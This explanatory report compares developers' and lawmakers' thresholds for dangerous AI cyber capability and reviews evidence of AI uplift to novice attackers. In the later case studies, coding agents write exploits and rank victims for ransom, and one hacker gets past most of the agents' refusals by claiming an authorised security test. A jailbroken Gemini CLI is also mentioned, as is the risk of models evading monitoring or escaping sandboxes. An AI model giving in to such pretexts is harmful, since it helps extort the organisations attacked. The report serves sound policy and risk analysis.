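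The main argument against the merger is that large numbers of small attacks may no longer count. The gang that attacks hundreds of dental practices a night was a clear case of cyber autonomy under versions 1.0 and 2.0. Whether its model would reach the current level depends on what Google means by "high impact". If the phrase still refers to attacks on well-defended organisations and national infrastructure, attacks on dental practices would not count, however many there were. If it refers to total effect, the gang's attacks might count, but only if Google considers $180 million a year severe.

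The attacks that Google DeepMind studied for Gemini 3 Pro don't settle the matter. It chose them for their high impact, and they included state espionage and attacks on national infrastructure. But they also included worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. A worm can do enormous total damage even if most of its victims lose little.

No published threshold would clearly require Google to add safeguards against automated extortion. A tracked level for cyber could have filled this gap, because small attacks may do significant harm in total without reaching a severe scale. Google could reasonably reply that a framework for severe harm should leave ordinary crime to its other policies, and Flynn and colleagues point out that the company applies safeguards before a model reaches any critical level.

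The current level is also harder for outsiders to check. In version 2.0, Google specified a tenfold saving, a year for comparison and the kinds of target. An independent group with access to AI tools from 2024 could have estimated the cost of a set of attacks with and without the new model and compared its answer with Google's. To check the current level, the group would have to estimate how many people would attack, how often, how successfully and with how much damage, and then guess how much harm counts as severe.

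Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts sometimes gave estimates of this kind that differed more than tenfold. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security. But it criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders, and for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The review makes the last point about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but it applies equally to cyber, where the level depends on the same undefined word.

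Google's published results also no longer give separate findings for uplift and autonomy. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, records both findings for one model under the two-level scheme. The model had reached neither level, but it had crossed the alert threshold for uplift, a test result suggesting that the level may be near. With a single finding, readers depend on the individual test results that Google chooses to publish to see which kind of attack a model is getting better at.

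Most of these problems come from the vague wording, and Google could fix them without bringing back two levels. It could state how much additional harm per year it considers severe, and whether losses from many small attacks count towards the total. For now, the framework has no clear place for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, which were the original reason for the cyber autonomy level.

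## How do other developers and lawmakers define dangerous cyber capability?

Google no longer has a separate level for automated attacks, but they are central to OpenAI's cyber thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety policy, has two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical. A model can reach either level in two ways.

| Level | One way to reach it | Another way to reach it |
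|---|---|---|
| High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | It automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | It automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| Critical | It finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits for them, without human intervention | It devises and carries out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal |

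OpenAI rates an ability High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. At the High level, OpenAI worries that automation could greatly increase the number of ordinary cyberattacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical level, someone acting alone might cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

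Both levels are mainly about automation, and High is also about scale. Neither mentions amateurs, whereas a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons by giving meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field.

This affects which attacks count. The gang that extorts dental practices uses a model that attacks hundreds of them a night, which clearly removes a bottleneck to scaling. The practices may not be "reasonably hardened", but the model could still reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of their vulnerabilities. A model that only coaches the man with a grudge against his electricity company automates nothing, so on a plain reading it falls short of High, even if he cuts off a city's power.

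*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from April 2025, objects to this requirement. It calls the High level vague and points out that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. But it expresses relatively little concern about cyber misuse in general, arguing that a company that keeps a model on its own servers will probably notice small-scale misuse and can withdraw the model before anything larger happens.

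OpenAI leaves some room for other kinds of help by writing that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating these tasks. In a later post, OpenAI said High covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industry. Under this explanation, the man's model might reach High because assistance is enough, while the gang's model might not because its attacks are simple and its victims poorly defended. An evaluator could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about each model depending on which of OpenAI's two descriptions they used.

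### How much harm OpenAI has in mind

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition is more precise than Google's "severe scale", and it sets a very high threshold. If each victim lost $50,000, a gang would have to attack four million businesses to do $200 billion of damage.

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk passes five tests:

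- Plausible: there is a path by which frontier AI could lead to the severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the outcome with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

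The "net new" test provides a baseline, which the cyber levels lack. It can also cover both of Google's original categories, because an outcome can be new in its scale, its cost or the kind of attacker who achieves it. The gang's attacks are new in scale and cost, and the man's attack is new because someone like him could not have carried it out before. OpenAI's reasons for tracking a risk can therefore cover attacks by amateurs, even though its cyber levels don't mention them.

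The requirement for immediate or irreversible harm could exclude some automated crime. If losses build up slowly over thousands of small attacks, victims and security companies have time to respond.

OpenAI's High cyber level also covers risks from the model itself. A model with strong hacking skills that could also work for a long time without direction might evade OpenAI's monitoring or break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track any other risk. It calls the ability to carry out such long sequences of actions "Long-range Autonomy" and studies it separately, without a threshold.

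### The four levels of 2023 and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four cyber levels:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Help with tasks such as translation, but not meaningfully carry out parts of an attack |
| Medium | Make attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed |
| High | Without human intervention, find high-value exploits against hardened targets and show that they work, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy |
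| Critical | Without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in all software, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a broad goal |

The Medium level in OpenAI's 2023 framework covered help to professionals, which the 2025 version leaves out. OpenAI reasoned in 2023 that carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill, usually learned from experience, so a model that sped up a professional would lead to more attacks or better ones. Dropping Low and Medium also removed a public scale for showing a model's progress towards High. Neither level had prevented a release, though, so the two remaining levels are the ones with consequences.

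OpenAI was also thinking partly of amateurs in 2023. It explained that advanced exploits would be useful to attackers "of many skill levels", presumably because using a finished exploit takes less skill than creating one. The 2025 version omits that explanation.

OpenAI's 2025 definition of High is easier to meet in some respects. The 2023 version required valuable exploits against hardened targets, because attackers could already buy weaker ones cheaply. The 2025 version requires only that the vulnerabilities be "operationally relevant", which OpenAI did not define. OpenAI also relaxed the standard for Critical from all software to many hardened critical systems. The old standard was nearly impossible to meet, since one program it couldn't exploit would have kept a model below Critical.

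OpenAI promised a further revision of its safety framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It had recently found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level, and its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that a rewrite was already in progress and that most of the existing framework dated from 2023.

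The announcement covers safeguards during training and testing and contains no new cyber definitions. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had repeated the 2025 definition of Critical. In November, the company was still using the same labels and rated a new model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by then.

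OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes Critical more loosely than the company's 2025 framework does. Under the framework, a model must find and exploit zero-days "without human intervention". *Path to Astra* describes a model that does this "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help with one step in ten would fit only the *Path to Astra* description.

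### Meta's three outcomes

OpenAI's definitions start from what a model can do, while Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent. Meta works out how an attack could lead to each one, then asks how much a model would contribute. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* listed three cyber outcomes, which Meta reworded in its 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Outcome | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
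| Cyber 1 | AI automates an entire attack on a company-sized network that follows best security practice | AI substantially lowers the barrier to, or cost of, an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 2 | AI automatically finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | AI automatically finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
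| Cyber 3 | Fraud and scams at scale cause widespread economic damage | Fraud, extortion and scams at scale cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |

The new wording of Cyber 1 includes both enablement (a lower barrier) and autonomy (a lower cost). Meta also relaxed its description of the target, which now needs only security "typical for that class of environment". An attack on a hospital with average defences fell between Google's two levels in 2025, but it would count under Cyber 1 if it did enough harm. Neither Meta nor Google gives a figure for how much harm is enough.

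Meta also changed its baseline. In 2025, it compared the cost of an AI attack with the black-market price of similar services. That price provides a starting cost for attacks by amateurs, which Google's tenfold test lacked. In 2026, Meta broadened the baseline to whatever cost or time would be feasible "within the ecosystem" without frontier AI.

Meta's 2026 framework distinguishes high-skill from low-skill attackers in its chemical and biological scenarios. None of its cyber outcomes specifies a skill level, although the framework's general description says that its scenarios make this distinction. An evaluator has to infer from the phrase "lowers the barrier" that Meta is concerned about less skilled attackers.

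Cyber 3 is unusual because it covers crimes that may need little hacking. The scenario includes "pig butchering", a scam in which criminals build a relationship with a victim over weeks before taking their money. Meta's examples of dangerous abilities include running tens of thousands of fake accounts and moving stolen money past anti-money-laundering checks. If AI could move money this way, it would remove the shortage of money mules that Herley thought was limiting bank theft.

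Of all these definitions, Cyber 3 also comes closest to covering the gang that extorts dental practices, since it mentions extortion and adds up losses across many victims. But Meta's scenario is about deceiving people, while the gang breaks into its victims' computers.

### Why Anthropic set no formal threshold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for some time described dangerous cyber capability without setting a threshold for it. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as quoted in METR's December 2025 comparison, defines "Cyber Operations" as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect.

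"Enhance" could cover help to both amateurs and experts, and "automate" covers attacks that involve neither. But the attacks must be sophisticated and destructive, so the gang's simple extortion would probably not count.

Anthropic had formal thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, each with required safeguards, but it listed cyber separately among capabilities that needed more investigation. It said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, it would test its models, consult experts and consider releasing models with advanced cyber skills in stages or only to certain users.

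Anthropic had reason to be uncertain, because a model that finds vulnerabilities is also useful to the people who patch them, which is much less true of a model that helps make a biological weapon. But OpenAI faced the same uncertainty and still defined two capability levels. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to decide what counts as dangerous cyber capability before it had a finished model to sell.

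The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's description in a table of its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. METR more accurately records it as a threat that Anthropic might add to its policy later.

### Developers that specify the attacker

Microsoft pays the most attention to the user's skill. It defines four levels of cyber capability, which the Frontier Model Forum sets out in full. At Low, a model can collect public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. At Medium, it helps low-skilled people with simple phishing and similar deception. At High, it meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, including on critical infrastructure. At Critical, it helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to use new strategies against hardened targets.

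The man with a grudge fits Microsoft's High level almost exactly. The gang does not, because its members already have the skills and each of their attacks is small. A plain reading of OpenAI's High level gives the opposite result. The two companies could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still differ on whether to rate it "High".

Microsoft's Critical level is also one of the few thresholds to cover help for elite hackers, the group that Google left out in 2024.

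A model reaches Amazon's threshold if someone of moderate skill, such as a person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, could use it to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate the development and use of exploits for them. A model that only taught such a person to find vulnerabilities by hand would therefore not reach it. Amazon's baseline is other publicly available research and tools, so it shifts as they change and is open to "risk creep".

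The most concrete definition in METR's comparison comes from Magic, the AI programming company. It gives three examples of a dangerous model:

- It cuts the cost to an expert of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least ten times.
- It gets access to secret information from a major government.
- It gives a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

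Researchers could not ethically test the last of these on a real power grid, but they would know who to recruit, how long to give them and how much to spend. No other developer in the comparison specifies all three.

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a broader threshold that covers automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. G42 and Meta are the only developers in METR's comparison whose cyber definitions clearly extend to targets without strong security.

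xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no specific cyber threshold in the policy METR quotes. It said that independent tests placed its models below the hacking ability of a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse harmful requests. It had identified critical steps in making chemical and biological weapons that it could block, and was still looking for equivalent steps in a cyberattack.

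### How the law defines the danger

Lawmakers in Europe and California have added their own definitions to the ones above, which developers chose themselves. The European and Californian definitions differ on whether the ability to help a human hacker is enough to count as dangerous.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, lists "cyber offence" as one of four specified systemic risks. The Code's definition, as quoted by METR, covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems. Under the Code, this includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, for example by automating the work of finding vulnerabilities or scaling up attacks.

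Lower barriers correspond to cyber enablement, and automation and scaling correspond to cyber autonomy. The EU therefore covers both, provided the attacks are sophisticated and large-scale. The gang's attacks are large-scale but not sophisticated.

The Code requires companies that sign it to define their own measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, and doesn't set a level at which a model counts as dangerous. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model reaches its top tier would need to add a new one.

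California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, which for cyber means that the model carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

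The cyber clause covers cyber autonomy but not cyber enablement. The man with a grudge was at the keyboard for weeks, so the clause would not cover his attack even if it killed hundreds of people. But for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the law counts "expert-level assistance" to a human attacker.

The gang's model might meet the condition about human oversight if the members start the model in the evening and leave it to run, but it would be much less likely to meet the one about harm. With losses of $50,000 per victim, a single incident would need more than 20,000 victims, and a court might treat each break-in as a separate incident. SB 53 therefore applies most clearly to an attack like an AI-driven worm, which needs no supervision and could do enormous damage in one outbreak.

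OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the EU and California rules. It takes its definition of cyber offence almost word for word from the EU and its figures for severe harm from California. Of its three cyber tiers, Tier 1 covers both help that is no better than public resources and material technical help with active operations that use known methods. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*.

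Unlike the High level, Tier 2 specifies a type of attacker. A model reaches it by giving "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". That description fits the gang well but the man with a grudge poorly, because he works alone.

One of the two OpenAI documents sets its bar for harm at more than $1 billion of damage and the other at hundreds of billions, yet their upper cyber levels are nearly identical. The same description of a model's abilities can hardly correspond to both amounts. This suggests that OpenAI based the levels on recognisable steps in hacking ability rather than on an amount of harm.

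### Where the definitions agree

The table compares the main definitions. Meta's wording is from 2026, and the other companies' wording, except OpenAI's, comes from METR's December 2025 comparison. The table omits xAI, which had no specific cyber threshold.

| Definition | Attacker | Target | Human involvement | Baseline | Scale or severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Reasonably hardened systems, or any with relevant vulnerabilities | Automated | Tools of 2021, in the test for tracking the risk | Removes limits on scaling attacks |
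| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Hardened systems | None, or only a broad goal | Same as High | Many critical systems, or one new kind of attack |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not specified | Systems with typical security | Not specified | No frontier AI | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not specified | Popular software | Automated | No frontier AI | Same as Cyber 1 |
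| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not specified | Individuals and organisations | Partly or fully automated | No frontier AI | Same as Cyber 1, across many victims |
| Anthropic (not a formal threshold) | Not specified | Not specified | Assisted or automated | None stated | Sophisticated and destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Assisted | None stated | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
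| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or well-resourced experts | Hardened targets, for the experts | Assisted | None stated | Major vulnerabilities, or new strategies |
| Amazon | Moderate skill | Not specified | Assisted, with automated exploits | Public research and tools | High-value vulnerabilities |
| Magic | Experts or a talented undergraduate | Critical infrastructure, major governments | Assisted | An expert's costs without the model | Tenfold cost cut, or a substantial chance of success |
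| G42 | Not specified | Secured or unsecured | Automated | None stated | Critical damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | Includes critical systems | Assisted or automated | None stated | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| California, SB 53 | Not specified | Not specified | No meaningful oversight | None stated | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident |

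The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members share the ideas of non-expert uplift and autonomous cyberattack. Nearly every member also gives weight to zero-days, and several companies emphasise well-protected targets.

The thresholds the Forum collected from six companies support some of these claims better than others. Every company except Google mentions zero-days or new vulnerabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI mention automation in their most serious levels. Only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill, and Amazon describes an attacker who is already moderately skilled. The Forum may be counting general phrases such as "significantly enhance" as help to amateurs, but those phrases could equally describe help to experts.

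Companies that use similar wording may still disagree about how much AI help counts as dangerous. They describe the necessary help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. All six companies are American-owned, and METR's longer list includes no Chinese developer, so the consensus may not extend to the whole industry.

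The definitions differ most on the simple, automated attacks on poorly defended organisations that Google singled out in 2024. G42 explicitly includes unsecured targets, and Meta includes targets with typical security and mass fraud, but both require great harm. Most other definitions require a hardened target, a new vulnerability or a sophisticated attack. OpenAI's High level could cover simple attacks because it addresses scale, but only if an evaluator decides the vulnerabilities are "operationally relevant".

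## Does AI let unskilled people carry out serious attacks?

The best evidence for cyber enablement would come from a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit people with no hacking experience and set them all the same tasks, modelled on real attacks. A randomly chosen half would be given an AI model. The other half, as the baseline, would use only the search engines and free tools that any attacker has. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

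*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a similar trial in biology, with laboratory sessions over eight weeks. One group had AI models and the internet, and the other had the internet alone. The internet-only group could use search engines and online textbooks and read forums, but the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

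Such trials are rare in cybersecurity. RAND ran the closest one for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 157 participants, some novices and some with more technical skill. Between September 2025 and January 2026, half attempted a set of hacking challenges with leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half attempted them without AI. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains.

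On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. But the differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

AI may still have had an effect. Suppose 39 novices had AI and 39 did not (a quarter of all participants in each group), and 38% of the first group and 20% of the second finished the easiest chain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +38 percentage points, so AI might have done nothing or nearly tripled the success rate. On the same assumptions, a trial would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points.

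The trial was also too small to rule out a dangerous effect on the harder chains. Even if none of 39 novices with AI had finished one, their true success rate could be as high as 7%. In the earlier hypothetical example of attacks on national infrastructure, a success rate of only 0.5% among 1,000 amateurs was enough to double the yearly damage.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If that is the main effect, AI would lead more people to seriously attempt an attack, but most would still get stuck at the hardest stage.

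Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. A novice who finished slowly with AI might never have finished without it, so the comparison could understate how much AI sped novices up.

The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with the safeguards in place. A capability threshold concerns what the model could help them do without those safeguards, which may be more.

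### Other studies of people

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a hacking competition in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams with AI were much more productive, but less skilled teams with AI had weaker outcomes. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants.

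Neither result is strong enough to refute the other. The competition did not assign AI to teams at random, so the less skilled teams that chose it may have been weaker to begin with. Both results may also be right, because beginners may benefit from a chatbot that explains things but struggle to supervise an agent that does the work.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a study of one computer science student over almost a year. She had about six years of experience with computer systems but none with hacking. She attempted five challenges from a national competition using an AI agent framework, and the researchers compared her results with those reported by 29 people who had tried the same challenges. They conclude that the AI made it easier to begin by giving her an overview and a structure to follow, which fits RAND's finding about onboarding.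 But the student was one of the two authors, and nobody attempted the challenges under the same conditions without AI.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study with 58 participants, found that AI helped people recognise phishing emails and intrusions. These are defensive tasks, so the finding doesn't show that AI helps people carry out attacks.

### Why a model's own score is not enough

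Researchers much more often test a model alone. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unassisted. Such a score has no baseline and leaves out the user. A novice may not know what to ask for, may fail to notice a wrong answer, or may give up after repeated refusals. But a person can sometimes help a stuck model, and then the score understates what the two could do together.

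Asking a model for criminal help and assessing its replies has some of the same limits. In work at AISI, Mai (2026) used a series of prompts for each of three crimes, which were romance scams, impersonating chief executives and identity theft. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the results depend on questions that a real novice might not have thought of. The estimates by Murray and colleagues are even less direct, because they rest on judgement rather than on observing people use a model.

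The user's skill matters less when the model carries out more of the steps itself. In RAND's trial, people used the models as chatbots and had to carry out the steps themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

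The researchers deliberately used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and intervened only to deal with stalled processes. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that most non-experts could not have carried out in 2025.

That goes slightly beyond their evidence. No novices took part in the second test. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could probably tell a stalled process from a slow one more easily than a beginner could. But the original trial had shown that people almost never solved the harder challenges without AI. Given that baseline, an agent that solves them from simple prompts is much stronger evidence of enablement than a high score on tasks nobody has tried by hand.

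The targets also had no active defenders to watch for the intruder, cut off access or repair the system during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests will probably need such defenders, which would make the tests much more complex and expensive to build.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that members of its staff without security training had obtained working exploits from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model to which it restricted access. If this result is typical, it matters because preparing the malicious code was the most common bottleneck in the attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, although an exploit is only one part of an attack. But the report is an anecdote from the model's developer, with no control group, and employees of an AI company are likely to be better at using models than most security novices.

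### Two cases from Anthropic

Unlike the trials, real crimes involve actual victims and people who intend harm. But nobody can rerun a crime without the model, so it is hard to know what the offender could have done before using it.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. The model scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped him break in, wrote malware and analysed the stolen files to set ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid.

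The man in this case may not have been an amateur, although many people cite him as one whom AI made dangerous. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, say that he had "limited technical skills". Anthropic doesn't say that in its account of the case. It emphasises speed and scale, arguing that one operator could now have the impact of a whole team. The man gave Claude a file setting out his preferred techniques, with detailed methods of attack and rules for choosing targets. That suggests he had some experience, although he could have asked another model to write the file.

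Anthropic says little about how well the victims defended themselves. The attacker chose them by scanning for systems with known weaknesses, so they were probably easier targets than most. One was a defence contractor, which might be expected to have better security.

The second case is closer to enablement. A seller based in the United Kingdom used Claude to develop ransomware, which he offered on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. It could encrypt a victim's files and included techniques for avoiding security software. Anthropic says he appeared unable to write the complex parts, or fix them when they failed, without Claude.

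Anthropic inferred this from his conversations with Claude, which don't show what he could have done alone. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write his malware, so people can rely on a model for convenience as well as for lack of skill.

Anthropic's report gives no sales figures for the seller's ransomware and names no victims. Criminals without much skill could already buy ransomware from others, so his customers may have gained little. If Anthropic is right about the seller, he benefited most, because AI apparently let him enter a trade that used to require expertise in cryptography and operating systems.

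### Amazon's firewall case

Amazon's security staff had better evidence of what an attacker couldn't do, because the attacker had left notes on a server that anyone could read. Their AWS report, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control the traffic in and out of a network, so breaking into them gave the attacker a route to the systems behind them.

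He got in by trying common passwords on devices whose management pages were open to the internet and required only a password. In several organisations, he then stole the complete database of users' credentials. He also targeted backup systems, which ransomware gangs often disable before locking files, though AWS does not report any ransomware.

AWS rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium. He used at least two commercial AI services to write his tools, plan his attacks and work out which commands to run. When a plan didn't match what he found on a network, he struggled to adapt it. His notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had patched them or closed off access, and he usually moved on to easier victims.

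The model therefore let him work at the scale of a larger team, but it did not enable him to defeat good defences. AWS, which sells security tools, uses the case to argue for basic precautions such as better passwords and patching. But his recorded failures support that advice, and a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat from AI would have had little reason to publish them.

### Amateurs with agents

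A later case more closely resembles RAND's test of Claude Code. The malware research group OALABS obtained the working files of a man who had used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, in more than 1,000 sessions. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, he broke into at least 14 companies with vague instructions full of typos. Claude identified publicly documented flaws in the systems he listed, wrote exploits for them, extracted data and ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay.

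Claude objected to the hacker's requests nine times and Codex once. He overcame most of these objections by claiming to be running an authorised security test. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports one refusal that held, when he tried to steal data from a person and their family.

The attacker's carelessness about his own identity is better evidence that he was a novice than his short, careless prompts, which an expert might also write to a capable agent. He had used the same copy of Claude to edit his CV, which included his real name and education. OALABS at first suspected that someone had planted the CV to mislead investigators. He had also put his tools on a server he had already broken into, and its owner knew the researchers.

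He doesn't seem to have made any money. One of the machines he reached was linked to a wallet containing about $4 million of bitcoin, but the file with its keys was encrypted. Although agents had taken him through most of the technical stages, he couldn't get past the encryption.

Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes another case, in which a man used Google's Gemini to control eight of a dental clinic's computers and get into its patient database. The security company TrendAI attributed all the coding, and 90% of the work of finding and fixing faults, to the AI. But the man was already running an earlier version of the same operation when he asked Gemini to rebuild it, and the AI's share of the work doesn't show whether he could have done it himself.

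### Cases with police accounts

Police in Japan have arrested teenagers in two cases that involved ChatGPT. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes a 15-year-old who used ChatGPT to help write a program that attacked an anime streaming service. The program cancelled about 46,000 accounts, and the company temporarily suspended the service.

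*15-year-old Japanese hacker successfully breaches Bandai!* (KK, 2026) reports that the hacker had taught himself for five years, so he was not a beginner despite his age. Many people spend less time than that training for a job in security.

In the other case, police accused a 17-year-old of using a program he had made with ChatGPT to access nearly 7.25 million customer records from a chain of internet cafes in January 2025, according to dev.ua's *ChatGPT helped a teenager from Osaka carry out a cyberattack*. His arrest does not prove the accusation or establish how much ChatGPT contributed. Courts may never determine ChatGPT's contribution, because prosecutors usually need to prove what a defendant did, not whether he could have done it without help.

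### Were these attacks sophisticated and severe?

Google's original enablement level required an amateur attacker and a sophisticated, severe attack. None of these cases clearly meets all three conditions.

| Case | Was the offender an amateur? | Was the attack sophisticated? | Was the harm severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Unclear; he supplied his own methods | Partly; it included custom malware | Serious data theft, but no reported shutdown of services |
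| Ransomware seller | Apparently | The software partly was | No named victims |
| 600 firewalls | Low to medium skill | No; weak passwords and known tools | Many victims, but no reported ransomware |
| 14 companies | Apparently | No; publicly documented flaws | No known profit or disruption |
| Dental clinic | Unclear | Moderately | One small victim |
| Streaming service | Self-taught for five years | Unclear | 46,000 accounts cancelled |
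| Internet cafes | Unclear | Unclear | 7.25 million records exposed |

The firewall and 14-company cases are the clearest examples of AI helping people with limited skill. They resemble cyber autonomy more than cyber enablement, because the targets were poorly defended and the attackers took whatever they could find. If Google was right in 2024 that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, AI mainly saved these two offenders work. But the man who broke into 14 companies with vague prompts may not have been able to breach even one alone. If so, Google underestimated how much skill simple attacks required.

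Amateurs may not need sophisticated methods to do severe harm. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are at particular risk because many have weak defences and outdated systems. An agent that can get an amateur into a badly protected company might also get him into a badly protected water utility, although cutting off the water supply would take further steps that none of these offenders attempted.

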